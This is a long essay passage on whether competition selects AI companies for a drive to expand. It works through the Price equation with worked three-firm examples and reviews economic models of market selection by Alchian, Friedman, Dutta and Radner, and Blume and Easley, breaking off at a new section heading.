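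Yudkowsky compares how accurately genes and companies are copied. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread, which takes 768 generations in his example. A second gene that depends on the first can then arise. Much of a company's character comes from its top people, and a new company can't copy them. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, no more than about four generations of selection can add up. Yudkowsky also measures selection in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. Bankruptcies that reduce an industry from sixteen firms to one contribute four bits, while the people who designed the surviving company may have contributed thousands.

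Commenters on the post replied that companies copy one another's ideas without reproducing. One, citing Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, suggested that selection acts on business plans rather than corporations. Another doubted that companies copy well, pointing to how few American firms had adopted statistical quality control after decades of promotion.

Yudkowsky seems to be right about complex adaptation. Godfrey-Smith explains that each round of selection helps build something like an eye by making the latest useful version common, which gives the next useful mutation many more places to occur. A few rounds of bankruptcy could not have produced a company's accounting system.

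The claim about AI firms requires much less, because a trait that some firms already have only needs to become more common. That can happen in one round of selection. Suppose that three firms out of ten put nearly everything they earn into expansion. If three of the other seven fail, the expanding firms go from 30 per cent of the industry to 43 per cent without any copying. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave a more alarming example, in which self-replicating machines have a switch that stops them from multiplying. If one machine's copies lack a working switch, they could multiply exponentially, even though nothing complicated has evolved. The shift among firms is less secure, because it lasts only as long as the survivors keep their habits.

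### The AI industry as a population

Perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, train models close to the most capable ones. Many more build products on those models, and start-ups of this kind open and close often enough for selection to act on them. But the worry about resource capture mainly concerns the dozen, and in a group that small, one chance event can outweigh a steady selection pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft before the board agreed to take him back. If the board had refused, the industry could look quite different today, for reasons that had little to do with any company's investment rule.

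The leading companies vary a lot in their origins. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, Google and Meta were advertising businesses long before they had chatbots, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund. They vary less in the trait that matters here, since nearly all of them want more chips and electricity. Yudkowsky warns in his post that when a trait varies only within a tiny band, selection can hardly move its average, however closely the trait goes with success. Earlier selection might have produced the uniformity. A simpler explanation is that people who don't want to spend enormous sums on computers don't try to build leading models.

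Technical knowledge spreads quickly in this industry. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral in 2023. California, where many of the American companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published an account of how it was trained. R1 also had open weights, so anyone could download an exact copy of the numbers that make up the model.

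A company that downloads DeepSeek's R1 model does not learn how DeepSeek decides what to invest. A tendency to pursue growth has to spread through founders, investors and imitation of a rival's strategy, or persist in a company's own routines, and all of these copy it far less exactly than a computer copies a model. AI companies have also shown little inertia. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and reorganised it in 2025, although Hannan and Freeman expected such changes to an organisation's core to be rare.

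Fast copying can also weaken selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements freely, the lines of descent among AI systems mix and natural selection weakens. Something similar may hold for firms. If every company copies the leader's habit within a few months, companies with the habit don't have time to outgrow those without it.

Exit is also a weak point, because prominent AI developers that fall behind have often ended up largely inside a bigger company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired much of Adept's team, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. Each larger company also paid to license technology, and left behind a smaller firm with the old name. It is hard to say whether a firm's traits disappear in such a deal. An acquisition can also spread a firm's habits. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2023 it put DeepMind's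 chief executive in charge of its combined AI research groups.

A low exit rate does not rule out selection, because differences in growth are enough, as they are for Lewontin's bacteria. A bigger problem is that Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising for years, whatever the research earns, so the size of their laboratories may reflect the parent company's wealth and patience more than anything the laboratories do. Independent developers need outside investors, and when a few backers decide which developers grow, the process is more like animal breeding than natural selection.

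Selection has also had little time to act on firms. The present race dates largely from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years before October 2026. Developers replace their models every few months, but this selects among models and techniques rather than firms, and most of the leading companies have not yet gone through one change of generation. Selection could by now have shifted the balance between ambitious and cautious firms, but the ambition itself must have had another source.

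## Calculating which way selection moves a market

Selection favours a trait in an industry when firms with more of it grow faster than firms with less. Simple arithmetic gives the direction of selection from each firm's size, growth and level of the trait. The result can be surprising, because the most profitable firms do not always grow faster than their competitors.

### The rule for market shares

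Suppose a firm holds a share *s* of an industry's capital at the start of the year. Its growth factor *w* is its capital at the end of the year divided by its capital at the start, so a firm that grows by 18 per cent has a growth factor of 1.18. If the whole industry starts with capital *K*, the firm starts with *sK* and ends with *wsK*. The industry ends with *w̄K*, where *w̄* is the average growth factor, weighted by share. Dividing the firm's final capital by the industry's gives its new share:

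*s′* = *s* × *w* / *w̄*

A firm gains market share only by growing faster than its industry. A firm that grows by 10 per cent loses share if the industry grows by 13 per cent. The rule does not include profit, which affects share only if it helps the firm grow.

### Three firms

Three hypothetical firms each start with $100 million of capital. Each earns a fixed return on its capital, reinvests a fixed share of its earnings and pays the rest to its owners. A firm's growth rate is its return multiplied by the share it reinvests, so firm A, which earns 20 per cent and reinvests 90 per cent of its earnings, grows by 18 per cent a year.

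| | Return | Reinvested | Growth | Share at start | After 1 year | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% | 33% | 35% | 48% | 75% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 10% | 33% | 32% | 24% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 12% | 33% | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Average return | | | | 21.7% | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Average reinvestment rate | | | | 63.3% | 63.9% | 69.6% | 80.7% |

The averages are weighted by capital. The industry reinvests more and more of its earnings and becomes slightly less profitable, although no firm has changed its return or its investment rule. B, the most profitable firm, loses most of its share.

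B's owners may not mind, since they receive $15 million in the first year while A's owners receive $2 million. But money paid to owners can't make the firm grow. In markets with uncertain earnings, the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a harsher version of this conflict between paying owners and surviving.

### The Price equation

In a larger industry, some firms also change their habits while others gain or lose share. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates these two sources of change.

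Let *z* be a firm's level of some trait, such as its reinvestment rate, and let a prime mark values at the end of the year. The industry's average is the sum of *sz* over all firms, so the change in the average is Σ*s′z′* − Σ*sz*. Subtracting and adding Σ*s′z* splits this into two parts:

change in average = Σ(*s′* − *s*)*z* + Σ*s′*(*z′* − *z*)

The left sum is the change due to shifting shares, with each firm's trait held at its old value. The right sum is the change inside firms, with each firm weighted by its new share. Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that this split is the product rule from calculus, applied to finite changes instead of infinitesimal ones.

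Now let *ω* be a firm's growth factor divided by the average growth factor. By the share rule, *s′* = *sω*. Since *ω* averages 1 across the industry, the sum on the left equals the covariance of *ω* and *z*, and the result is the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*ω*, *z*) + E(*ω*Δ*z*)

To find the covariance, we multiply each firm's difference from average growth by its difference from the average trait value, then average the products. The covariance is positive when firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls this term selection and the other transmission. E is an average weighted by starting shares, so the transmission term is the average change in the trait within firms, with fast-growing firms counting for more.

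The covariance should account for all of the first year's change in the three-firm market, because no firm changed its rule.

| Firm | Reinvestment rate, distance from average | *ω*, distance from 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +26.67 points | +0.0412 | 1.10 |
| B | −23.33 points | −0.0294 | 0.69 |
| C | −3.33 points | −0.0118 | 0.04 |

The products average 0.61, which is the rise from 63.33 to 63.94 per cent. B reinvests little, but it contributes to the rise by losing share, just as a high reinvester does by gaining share.

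The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner replies that this explanation would be useful to a child learning what the game is about, and that the equation similarly defines selection. The equation also counts luck as selection. If A had grown because of a lottery win, the covariance would be the same. Gardner's remedy is to use each firm's expected growth instead of its actual growth, but balance sheets don't show expected growth.

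### When one firm copies another

Suppose B grows by 10 per cent in the first year as before, but adopts A's rule on the last day and will reinvest 90 per cent from then on. The selection term is still 0.61 points. The within-firm term is B's new share, 32.35 per cent, multiplied by its change of 50 points, or 16.18 points. The industry's average rises to 80.1 per cent, a level that selection alone would take almost 29 years to reach.

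B now reinvests 90 per cent of its 25 per cent return, so it grows by 22.5 per cent a year, faster than A. The average return, which had been falling, starts to rise. Selection had been lowering the average only because the most profitable firm was paying out most of its earnings.

The size of each term depends partly on convention. Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses an alternative, which Okasha prefers, that does not weight the change within firms by growth. Imitation then accounts for 16.67 points and selection for only 0.12. The total is the same, but a dispute about how much "selection" contributed may really be about which convention to use.

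Applying the calculation to a real industry also requires rules for matching the firms at the end of the period with those at the start. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, count spin-offs with their parent company, split a merged firm in proportion to the original sizes of its parts, and add separate terms for entry and exit. The entry term can be large. A newcomer with $10 million of capital and a 100 per cent reinvestment rate that joined the original three firms at the end of the first year would raise the average by about one point, more than the whole year's selection did. Andersen and Holm also note that when economists split productivity growth in an equivalent way, selection often accounts for a fairly small part of it.

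### Traits that move together

A higher return helps a firm grow. If B earned only 20 per cent and still reinvested 40 per cent of it, it would grow by 8 per cent instead of 10. But in this market the firm with the high return also has the lowest reinvestment rate. In the first year, the direct advantage of a high return adds about 0.02 points to the industry's average return, while its link with low reinvestment subtracts about 0.07, so the average falls.

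In *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) simulated markets of 100 firms in which a middling level of one trait was best for growth, while more of another was always better. When the two traits were strongly correlated, the average level of the first kept rising even where more of it, other things being equal, slowed a firm's growth. They call this kind of selection confounded. They suggest that if firms with large administrative departments also tend to have high labour costs, selection for low costs could shrink the average department below its most efficient size.

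Biologists separate the effects of correlated traits by estimating each trait's effect on growth while holding the others fixed. The same precaution applies to AI companies. If the companies that seek the most computing power also have the best researchers, they could gain share because of the researchers, and the covariance would still show selection moving the industry towards seeking more computing power.

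### Why the industry is full of growers, and why a firm is one

After thirty years, firm A, which reinvests nearly everything it earns, holds three-quarters of the capital in the example. Selection explains why most of the capital belongs to a firm that reinvests so much, but not why A does so, because A did this from the first day and would have done it even if its rivals had grown faster.

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction in 1984. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates it with a woman called Rose, who chooses only blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why her current partner, Thom, has blue eyes, since he had them before they met.

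Sober's view is controversial when applied to organisms, because natural selection affects which ones are born as well as which survive. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, objects to Sober's assumption that selection helps to explain an individual's trait only if different selection would have given the same individual a different trait. Birch argues that a cause can help to explain an outcome even when removing it would have made no difference. In his example, a traveller is stuck in London because there are leaves on the line there and the train drivers are on strike in Paris. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got him to Paris, and neither would ending the strike alone, yet both help to explain why he is still in London. Witteveen defends Sober against this and other objections.

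Birch's argument might apply to a spin-off that inherited its investment rule from a company that would have failed without that rule. The argument helps much less with A, which had its rule before the market had selected anything. Most of the leading AI companies are in the same position as A.

Competition can still affect what a single firm does. If B copies A because B is losing market share, market pressure helps explain B's new rule. Andersen and Holm describe such reactions as an indirect influence of selection. But the pressure works through a decision, and a different board might have chosen to sell the company instead.

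### What happens when outside money comes in

The three-firm calculation assumes constant returns, so A earns 20 per cent whether it has $100 million of capital or the $14 billion it has after thirty years. It also assumes that A can expand 143-fold without driving down the price of what it sells or driving up the wages it pays, and that no firm can raise money from outside.

Suppose outside investors notice B's higher return and each year give it new capital equal to 10 per cent of what it already has. B then grows by 20 per cent a year and overtakes A. After thirty years B has 58 per cent of the industry's capital, and the average return has risen to 22.9 per cent. The average reinvestment rate has fallen from 63.3 to 58.9 per cent. Selection now favours low reinvestment, although every firm has the same reinvestment rule as before.

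Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, compared markets with and without outside finance. Where firms could invest only their own earnings, survival depended on the owners' patience as well as their firms' returns, so a patient owner could drive out an impatient one whose firm earned a higher return. Once investors could choose among firms, selection acted on the investors' decision rules instead, because a firm's growth depended on its backers' wealth. In some of their examples, investors with mistaken expectations grew richer and kept inefficient firms going indefinitely. For an AI developer that spends far more than it earns, the reinvestment rate may be a poor predictor of growth, and its ability to persuade people to fund it would be a better trait to measure.

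### Markets with no steady direction

In the three-firm market A's advantage stays the same however large A becomes. Often an advantage depends on what rivals are doing. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) models two kinds of trader, and the kind with the higher payoff gains share. One kind has an advantage *θ* when it is rare, and the advantage falls in a straight line as its share *x* rises:

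advantage = *θ* − *kx*

The advantage disappears when *x* = *θ*/*k*. Suppose that aggressive firms, which buy every chip they can get, grow 6 percentage points faster than cautious firms when few others are buying. As aggressive firms become more common, they bid up the price of chips, and they would grow 4 points slower than cautious firms if nearly every firm did the same. Then *θ* is 6, *k* is 10, and the aggressive firms settle at 60 per cent of the industry. If they start with 80 per cent, selection reduces their share towards 60 per cent.

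An advantage can also grow with size, as when larger firms have lower costs. The economist Mariana Mazzucato found that such a market can settle in more than one state, depending on which firms get ahead early. Blume and Easley found that a market may never settle if prices respond strongly enough to output, because firms that expand make their own business less profitable and their rivals' more so. Market shares can then keep cycling or moving irregularly.

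Conditions can change from outside as well. Suppose that every fifth year brings a crash in which A, with no cash in reserve, loses 30 per cent of its capital, while B and C merely stop growing. Over five years, A grows by 36 per cent, B by 46 per cent and C by 57 per cent. A grows fastest in four years out of five but still loses share. Calculating the covariance in a good year would therefore give the wrong long-run direction.

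Even in a stable market, selection eventually runs out of differences between firms to act on. The covariance between firms' growth and a trait equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to growth against the trait, so without variance there can be no selection. Andersen and Holm call variance the fuel of selection. In the three-firm market, the variance of the reinvestment rate is slightly higher after ten years than at the beginning, then falls as A takes over. After a hundred years, the average reinvestment rate is 89.8 per cent, and it can never pass 90 unless some firm tries a higher rate.

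Selection can act on a trait without moving its average. If moderately cautious firms do best, selection removes the most and least cautious firms and leaves the average where it was. Andersen and Holm call this stabilising selection. They also describe diversifying selection, in which firms at both extremes grow faster than those in the middle. To detect either, a researcher has to check whether a firm's growth correlates with its distance from the average, as well as with its level of the trait.

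### What Fisher's theorem promises

In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It links the increase in fitness that selection causes to the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, many readers took the theorem to mean that natural selection always makes a population fitter.

If each firm's growth factor stays fixed, replacing the trait in the Price equation with the growth factor gives a market version. The covariance term becomes the variance of the growth factors divided by their average. In the three-firm market, the average growth rate rises from 13.33 to 13.44 per cent after one year, which matches the formula. It keeps rising as long as the firms' growth rates differ and stay fixed.

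Real growth rates do not stay fixed. If expansion by all three firms pushed up wages and cut each firm's growth by two points, average growth in the second year would be 11.44 per cent. Selection would still have added its tenth of a point, but the industry would grow more slowly than before. Fisher's theorem has the same limit. Frank explains that it covers only the change in fitness caused by changes in gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene held constant. Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about how mean fitness evolves. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as a proposal for defining fitness and the part of a change "due to natural selection", along with a result that holds if both definitions are accepted.

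*The purpose of adaptation* nevertheless uses the theorem as the formal basis for saying that organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise their fitness, whether or not they succeed. The closest equivalent for firms would be that they look as if their purpose were to grow. The theorem gives no basis for saying that they look as if they were trying to earn a high return, and in the three-firm market the average return falls every year.

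The economist Stanley Metcalfe turned Fisher's theorem into a more general principle for markets. Under this principle, the speed at which average behaviour changes in a constant environment depends on how much behaviour varies. Holm and colleagues think real economies seldom meet the principle's conditions, because the environment shifts and a firm must compete for customers, staff and capital in markets that may reward different things.

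## Finding out what markets select for

Most economists who compare markets with natural selection have had one trait in mind, the pursuit of profit. They disagree about how much profit a firm needs to survive, and some have shown that maximising profit can ruin the firm.

### The travellers from Chicago

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so travellers on the others soon run out of fuel. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be travelling. Those who keep going were only lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed course.

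A firm that takes in more than it spends can stay in business, whatever its managers were trying to do, while one that keeps losing money disappears. The test of survival is therefore "realized positive profits", not maximum profits. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody in it is running hard.

Alchian doubted that "maximise profit" made sense as advice. If one plan would earn $10 million on average but might lose $5 million, and another would earn a nearly certain $8 million, the advice doesn't tell a manager which to choose. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces this doubt to Alchian's work on the cost of warplanes at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Alchian found that the usual formula for the labour needed to build 1,000 aircraft was wrong by 25 per cent on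 average.

His own predictions were about populations of firms. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used little labour relative to their capital now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. An economist who assumed that managers respond to wages would have predicted this change correctly, even though no manager responded.

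Alchian did not think managers act at random. They copy firms that have done well, and sometimes innovate by copying badly. They also learn by trial and error, but he doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and still be far from the top of the mound, because it would have to go down before it could go higher. Levallois reads Alchian as expecting an industry to end up with only profit maximisers, but Alchian seems less certain of that in his own text. He wrote that success comes from the actions people actually try, "not from some set of perfect actions", and he used a coin-tossing game to warn that even a very old firm may have survived by luck.

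### Friedman's stronger claim and Winter's doubts

Milton Friedman refereed Alchian's paper, and in 1953 he made a bolder argument. He said economists can treat firms as if they maximised their expected returns, just as we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that he has solved the equations of motion. The player hasn't solved them, but he would not be an expert if his shots didn't come close to the solutions. Friedman argued that a firm will gain the resources to expand when its decisions fit profit maximisation, whatever determines those decisions. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources and "can be kept in existence only by the addition ...", a line quoted in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999).

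This goes well beyond Alchian, whose firms only have to beat their actual rivals. If no firm in an industry maximises profit, selection can't favour one that does. Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, argued in 1951 that where competition is intense, only firms at or very near the optimum earn enough to survive. That may be true of wheat farms, but it is harder to believe of an industry with a few large firms, each somewhat protected from the others.

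Sidney Winter was one of several critics who complained that Alchian had named no hereditary mechanism. The complaint applies even more strongly to Friedman, who allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit or pure chance. If a firm sets its price every month by rolling dice, a lucky roll in March doesn't make a good price in April any more likely. The firm has more money than before, but it has no good habit that selection could make more common. Winter and Richard Nelson later developed the theory of routines, which would make a firm's behaviour persist.

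Friedman's argument also holds only if profitable firms grow. Winter, and later Nelson and Winter, modelled this by having firms expand out of retained earnings. As Blume and Easley explain in their survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), profit maximisers' retained earnings grow fastest in these models, so these firms eventually dominate the market. But the result depends on fixed prices and on every firm having access to the same technology.

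Nelson and Winter saw that when prices can change, the most profitable rule under one set of conditions may do badly under another. For example, running a factory at full capacity works well when prices are high but badly when they are low, and firms that follow this rule help lower prices as they expand. A firm with the best rule for the new conditions could already have gone bankrupt under the old ones. Tjalling Koopmans had argued in 1957 that economists who rely on a selection process should model that process. When Blume and Easley did so in 2002, they found that inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

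### How maximising profit leads to bankruptcy

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm's earnings vary at random around an average, and an entrepreneur decides when to pay money out. At any moment,

capital = starting capital + total earnings so far − total payouts so far

The firm fails the first time its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of everything the firm will ever pay out, discounted at the market rate of interest. They considered using earnings instead, but a firm that maximised its earnings would never pay anything out, so its investors would get nothing for their money.

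A dollar kept in the firm protects against future losses, but each further dollar does less to prevent ruin. Dutta and Radner also assume that extra capital earns less and less as the firm grows. At some level of capital, which they call *b*\*, another dollar is worth as much kept in the firm as paid out to its owners. The best policy is therefore to pay out nothing while capital is below *b*\* and to pay out any excess above it at once.

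Under this policy, the firm's capital can never stay above *b*\*. Each time it reaches that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will take it to zero before it gets back. The chance may be small, but the firm faces it repeatedly and can never build a larger reserve. Dutta and Radner proved that such a firm fails with probability 1 and that its expected lifetime is finite.

Other policies give a firm a chance of lasting forever. If it pays out a constant amount *w* each year, less than its average earnings *m*, the probability that it never fails is

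1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y* / *s*]

Here *y* is the firm's starting capital and *s* is the variance of its yearly earnings. Its reserves tend to grow, so if it survives the early years, later losses are less and less likely to bankrupt it.

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Dutta and Radner's formulas put *b*\* at about $84 million. If the firm starts with that much capital, its choices look like this:

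| What the firm pays out | Expected present value of payouts | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ever | $0 | 99% |
| $5 million a year | $94 million | 88% |
| $8 million a year | $134 million | 57% |
| Everything above $84 million | $200 million | 0% |

The policy in the last row is worth far more to the owners than the other three, and it is the only one certain to end in bankruptcy.

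How much this matters depends on how soon the firm fails. The profit-maximising firm in the example lasts 121 years on average, which is longer than most people would care about. But if the standard deviation of its earnings is $40 million, its expected life falls to 26 years, even though it now holds $144 million in reserve under the best policy. So the result matters more in a volatile industry than in a steady one.

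It also takes time to show up in the make-up of an industry. Suppose that each year brings one new profit maximiser with an expected life of 121 years, and one new firm that will never fail. The number of profit maximisers levels off at around 121, while the number of firms that never fail reaches 1,000 after a thousand years. Dutta and Radner conclude that practically all the surviving firms will eventually be ones that do not maximise profit. But counting firms can mislead. They mention an earlier model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

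### Who would fund such a firm?

Dutta and Radner argue that investors can have reason to back an entrepreneur who retains money that a profit maximiser would pay out, because the best projects earn more than investors require. Suppose a project could return $1.50 in present value for each dollar invested, and the market requires only $1.20. The entrepreneur can then give investors 80 per cent of what a profit-maximising firm would pay out, at the same times, and leave in the firm the 20 per cent that he could have taken for himself. When the profit-maximising firm would have failed, this one still has the retained money. If from then on it pays out less than it earns on average, it may last forever. The investors lose nothing, because the retained money comes from the entrepreneur's share.

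This works only if the market's required return is lower than the best projects can offer. Dutta and Radner think it usually is, because firms differ in productivity. If there were enough equally good projects to absorb all the available money, investors could demand the whole $1.50. Every entrepreneur who wanted funding would have to maximise profit, and every funded firm would eventually fail. Imitation would lead to this only if anyone could copy the best technology instantly and without limit. If copying takes any time at all, some entrepreneurs can get funding without maximising profit.

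Refinancing weakens the result somewhat. If a profit-maximising firm can raise new money whenever its capital runs out, it can survive through endless rescues. Dutta and Radner reply that each rescue is likely to cost more than the one before, and that the owners will eventually prefer to scrap the firm. That seems reasonable for an ordinary company, but less so for one whose backers are very rich and have their own reasons to keep it going.

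A company that hoards large reserves and makes modest payouts is a tempting takeover target, since a buyer could pay out the reserves and run it for profit. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model, but they suggest that the effect on hoarding depends on the cost of a takeover fight, including the loss of know-how if the managers leave. If that cost is moderate, the threat of a takeover would limit hoarding without ending it. An entrepreneur with enough votes to block any sale could hoard as much as he liked.

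### Patience and accuracy among investors

If investors judged the odds correctly and could trade on every contingency, they would never fund a firm that did not maximise profit, and Friedman's hypothesis would hold from the start. But investors who misjudge the odds can keep other firms going, so whether those firms survive depends on which investors hold on to their wealth.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study this question in complete markets, where for every possible event people can buy a security that pays out only if the event happens. Suppose the only uncertainty is a series of fair coin tosses. Ann knows the coin is fair, while Ben believes it lands heads 57 per cent of the time. Each has $100 and divides it between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, which is the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility. A security that pays $1 on heads then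 costs 53.5 cents, the average of their beliefs. If the coin lands heads, Ann ends up with $93 and Ben with $107. If it lands tails, she has $108 and he has $92. At these prices, one head and one tail would leave Ann half a per cent richer and Ben 1.5 per cent poorer. If they are equally patient, nearly all the wealth eventually goes to Ann, and the price of the heads security approaches the correct 50 cents.

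Ben can make up for his mistake by consuming less and investing more. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy into a survival index:

survival index = log *β* − Σ *ρ* log(*ρ*/*ρᵢ*)

The discount factor *β* measures patience. Someone with a *β* of 0.98 values consumption in the next period at 98 per cent of the same consumption now. The sum is the relative entropy of the investor's beliefs, where *ρ* is the true probability of an event and *ρᵢ* is the probability the investor gives it. It is zero for perfectly accurate beliefs and grows as they become less accurate. Ben's belief about the coin has a relative entropy of about 0.01. If his discount factor is 0.98, his index is −0.020 − 0.010 = −0.030. If Ann's discount factor is 0.96, her index is lower, at −0.041, even though her beliefs are perfectly accurate.

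Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero in the long run. Here Ann vanishes, and prices come to reflect Ben's mistaken view of the coin. This happens slowly. If they start with equal wealth, Ann is still richer than Ben after 100 tosses in about a quarter of cases.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that if everyone in a complete market is equally patient and some investors have correct expectations, only investors with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended this to a much wider class of complete-market economies. So Friedman's intuition can be right for investors. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these economies, so a timid investor and a bold one with the same patience and beliefs have the same survival index.

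The index has limits even in complete markets. When several investors share the top score and there are more than three possible events, one of those investors can still vanish because his beliefs lie between everyone else's. Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about who vanishes when investors learn and differ in patience. The simpler result for fixed beliefs rests on the law of large numbers and doesn't need that theorem. A more serious limit for a booming industry is that the proofs assume an economy of bounded size. Blume and Easley's *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010) lists consumption that grows too quickly among the reasons selection for correct beliefs can fail.

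### When investors cannot trade on everything

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a security for every possible future. An investor who thinks everyone else is too optimistic about a new technology may have no good way to bet against it. In such markets, the best-informed investors can lose out even if they are as patient as anyone else.

In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some investors are too optimistic about what an asset will pay. They save heavily to buy it, which pushes up its price. Investors with accurate beliefs see that the asset is now a poor deal, so they consume more today and save less. Their decision is correct by their own standards, but their share of the wealth shrinks as the optimists' share grows. The most profitable company in the three-firm example lost share in much the same way.

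Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1991, when they argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market. But in their model the traders had no effect on prices. Blume and Easley object that if such traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes and better-informed traders might profit at their expense. It is also possible for both kinds of trader to survive, as in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026).

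### Growth, hoarding and risk

These models give different answers about the traits that matter for the claim about AI firms.

| Model | Growth | Hoarding capital | Taking risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchian | Optional for a firm that makes a profit | Optional | Sometimes pays off, by luck |
| Friedman | Pays until further expansion stops adding to profit | Pays only if it adds to profit | Only the average return counts |
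| Dutta and Radner | Reserves must grow, but the business need not | Helps a firm to survive | Caution helps a firm to survive |
| Blume and Easley, complete markets | Wealth shifts to patient and accurate investors | Saving helps | Attitude to risk has no effect on survival |
| Blume and Easley, incomplete markets | Wealth can shift to optimists | Saving too much can win | Unjustified confidence can win |

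Caution has the clearest advantage in Dutta and Radner's model. A firm that cares only about survival chooses the activity with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. It would turn down a project that raised its average earnings from $10 million to $12 million but increased their variance by half. A profit maximiser behaves this carefully only when it is nearly out of money. As its capital approaches *b*\*, it takes the project with the highest average earnings, however risky.

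Repeated betting gives another reason for caution. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to increase the stake by 60 per cent or to halve it. The average gain is 5 per cent, but a firm that stakes all its capital each time and wins once and loses once is left with 80 cents of every dollar. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out how much to bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, and for many gambles the answer is far less than everything. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that when savings rates are fixed, markets select for the fastest expected growth in wealth share, so an investor who takes too much risk can lose out to one who takes less.

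A firm can be patient and hold large reserves without having a drive to expand. The firm in the earlier example that pays out $5 million a year can survive for centuries and build up a fortune in cash, but it still earns only $10 million in an average year and has no need for more staff, customers or factories. A patient investor can likewise grow rich by lending to a government. Alchian's argument gives the least support for a drive to expand, since a small, profitable firm can stay small indefinitely. Friedman's profit maximiser does expand, but it stops when the next dollar spent on growth would bring in less than a dollar.

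The idea that markets select for a drive to expand has more support in Winter's models, where firms fund growth from retained earnings, and in incomplete markets, where investors who overrate an industry can grow richer while investing heavily in it. Even then, a firm could expand simply because its backers are optimistic, and stop when they change their minds or run out of money.

Dutta and Radner also assume that returns fall as capital grows, because otherwise the maximum profit in their model would be either zero or infinite. This assumption excludes the case in which expansion would be most profitable. A developer that expects each larger computer to earn proportionally more than the last has no reason to stop at any *b*\*. Their theorem does not cover whether such a developer would survive longer than a more cautious rival.

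## Measuring selection in real industries and separating it from luck

Theories of market selection differ on which firms a market rewards. Records of real firms can help settle the question, but they also reflect a lot of luck. Some firms grow for decades because of something they do and others because events went their way, and the two can look the same from outside.

### Coin-tossers who last a thousand years

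Alchian took his coin-tossing game from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. Half the pairs stop after the second toss, but about a hundred are still playing after ten years (an exact calculation gives closer to eighty). If they leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so are still playing after a thousand years. The number of pairs left is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so it takes a hundred times as long to shrink to a tenth.

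A pair that has lasted ten years has about a 70 per cent chance of lasting another ten. Someone who didn't know the rules might conclude that weak players drop out early and strong ones remain. Firms show a similar pattern, since about half of new firms close within five years and older firms fail less often. This pattern by itself isn't evidence that the market has removed the bad firms.

Alchian thought that nobody could infer anything from a firm's hundred years in business without knowing how many firms had started and how large, risky and frequent their gambles were. Information about the firms from before the outcome also helps separate selection from luck. In Borel's coin-tossing game, nothing about the players on the first morning would predict who was still playing ten years later. Luck becomes a poor explanation if, across many firms, including those that later failed, what firms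 do in one period predicts which of them grow in the next.

### Firms that grow at random

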